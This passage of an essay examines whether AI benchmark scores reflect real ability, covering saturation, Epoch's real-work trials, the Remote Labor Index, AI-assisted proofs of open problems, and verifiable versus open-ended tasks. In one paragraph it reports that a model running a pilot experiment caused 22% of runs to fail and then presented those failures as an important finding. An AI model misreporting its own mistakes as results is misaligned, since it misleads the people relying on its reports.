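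Public and private benchmarks showed no significant difference in saturation, where top scores bunch together. If leaked answers were the main cause of saturation, private tests should have saturated later. Taken at face value, the finding suggests that much of the rise in scores came from better models or from training towards the tests' format, which keeping a test private does not prevent.

But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all public benchmarks were saturated and only a quarter of private ones, a sample of four private benchmarks would still contain two or more saturated ones about 26% of the time. The index also measures how close the scores are, not how high, so a benchmark on which five models all scored 30% would count as saturated. The study therefore can't show what share of the rise is due to memorisation. The GSM1k comparison measures this more directly,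 and it found that some models did worse on new problems but the leading ones did hardly any worse.

Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues cited ARC-AGI as an unsaturated example, but several models have since reached 98.5% on its first version.

### Do the scores predict practical work?

Psychologists have test scores and job ratings for thousands of workers, so they can argue over whether the correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.22 or 0.51. Few benchmark makers have comparable data. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain request into a database query. About 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages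 depend on judgement, since pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. A benchmark that hasn't been checked against real-world performance may still be good, but its users have to take that on trust.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) claim in *On the Measure of a Model* that intelligence-style tests fail to predict performance on practical tasks. They plotted models' ARC-AGI scores against their results on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and on benchmarks of science questions, extracting information from text, and coding. Models that did better on ARC-AGI did not always do better on the other benchmarks.

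That is weak evidence, because even useful tests often rank models differently. If two tests correlate at 0.7 and scores follow bell curves, they will rank about a quarter of model pairs in opposite orders. The practical tasks were also benchmarks, including OpenBookQA, which Baidu's base model had largely memorised.

Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality, meaning how well a model performs across a range of tasks, instead of intelligence. They point out that two models can have the same average score even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other only trivial ones. Their measure is 1 divided by the spread of a model's successes along a scale of difficulty. As written, it penalises ability, because a model that solves everything up to difficulty 5 scores 0.31, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 scores only 0.11.

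Epoch AI tested models more directly, on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

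When asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic marker that checked only whether the experiment had run could have missed the mistake.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The index was a better guide to how their predecessors compared. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), and these two also did about equally well on the October work tasks. The 17-point gap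 in November is a reason to be cautious about relying on the index, but there were too few tasks and models to show how often it misleads.

Epoch's choice of tasks also partly explains why no model passed any of them. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If Epoch drops each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail.

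The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which made the leading model.) People judge the work, partly because appearances can mislead. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed.

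Models' success at freelance work rose more than sixfold while benchmark scores were also climbing fast. The higher scores reflected real improvement, but a score of 90% did not mean that a model could do anywhere near 90% of the work.

### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem has no known solution for a model to recall. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

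In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The same month, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic announced that its model had solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

These results show that language models can do more than repeat answers they have seen. Memory still matters, because a new proof uses methods that a model has learned from earlier papers, much as the child used memorised tables to work out 17 × 8.

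The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about whether the Navier–Stokes solution drew on unpublished work. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his research with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that research. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

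If OpenAI's staff heard about the method and pointed the agents towards it, people made one of the most important choices, and the model deserves less credit for originality. That would resemble the human help that Kriuk wants to count against a system. If the prompts reached the model through training, no search of published text could detect the leak. Either way, the agents would still have had to produce a complete proof. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof for the harder case with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao describes it in a post on the unforced Navier–Stokes singularity.

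Open problems are a poor test in one respect, because the successes alone do not give a success rate. Gary Marcus raises this in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, about an earlier set of ten conjectures that OpenAI said its model had solved. He quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who asked how many conjectures the company had tried. Ten successes in ten attempts would be astonishing. Ten in fifty would be 20%, and ten in 11,000, another of Davis's possibilities, would be about 0.1%.

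The amount of computing also matters, at least under Wang's definition. If all 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, the total was 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years. Under the performance definition, the result comes close to Chen and colleagues' third tier, revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

The open problems also provide an outside check on mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the fourth level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and says that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. A system that had only memorised FrontierMath's answers could get the same score, but it could not prove anything new. The new results are therefore good evidence that much of the 98% reflects ability, though they don't show that all of it does.

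### Work that a program cannot check

Marcus accepts that the mathematical results are impressive but doubts that they reveal much about other abilities. Marcus considers inferring general intelligence from success in mathematics an example of the fallacy of composition, which assumes that what is true of a part is true of the whole. People who are brilliant at mathematics may struggle to write well or to understand other people. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and then failed as a tool for treating cancer.

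One reason to expect AI to do unusually well in mathematics is that a program can check a proof, so developers can reward a model for every correct one. Another is that they can generate as many practice problems as they like, with answers that are certain to be right. The same is largely true of programming. Military strategy is different, because developers can't check a strategy this way or generate millions of realistic wars for a model to practise on.

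In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they similarly see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Epoch's results fit this view, because the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work requiring judgement. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz also found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had trouble working out what the user wanted.

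Marcus's argument shows only that success need not carry over. His essay, which appeared before the Navier–Stokes result, quotes Davis as saying that the ten conjectures were nowhere near the level of the problems David Hilbert set out in 1900. A few months later the Riemann hypothesis, which is on Hilbert's list, was proved.

AI models are also getting better at open-ended work, as the rise in the Remote Labor Index shows. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this, but the model worked out how to control the keys from the code of two existing apps and wrote six games. It still fell well behind people in some areas, but given this progress, the chasm may be a delay of unknown length.

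Benchmarks lean heavily towards work that a program can check. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81% of benchmarks marked at least some answers by exact match. Tasks with one correct answer are the easiest to mark and also the easiest to train on, so an average benchmark score can overstate how well a model will do at open-ended work, even if the model has seen none of the test items.
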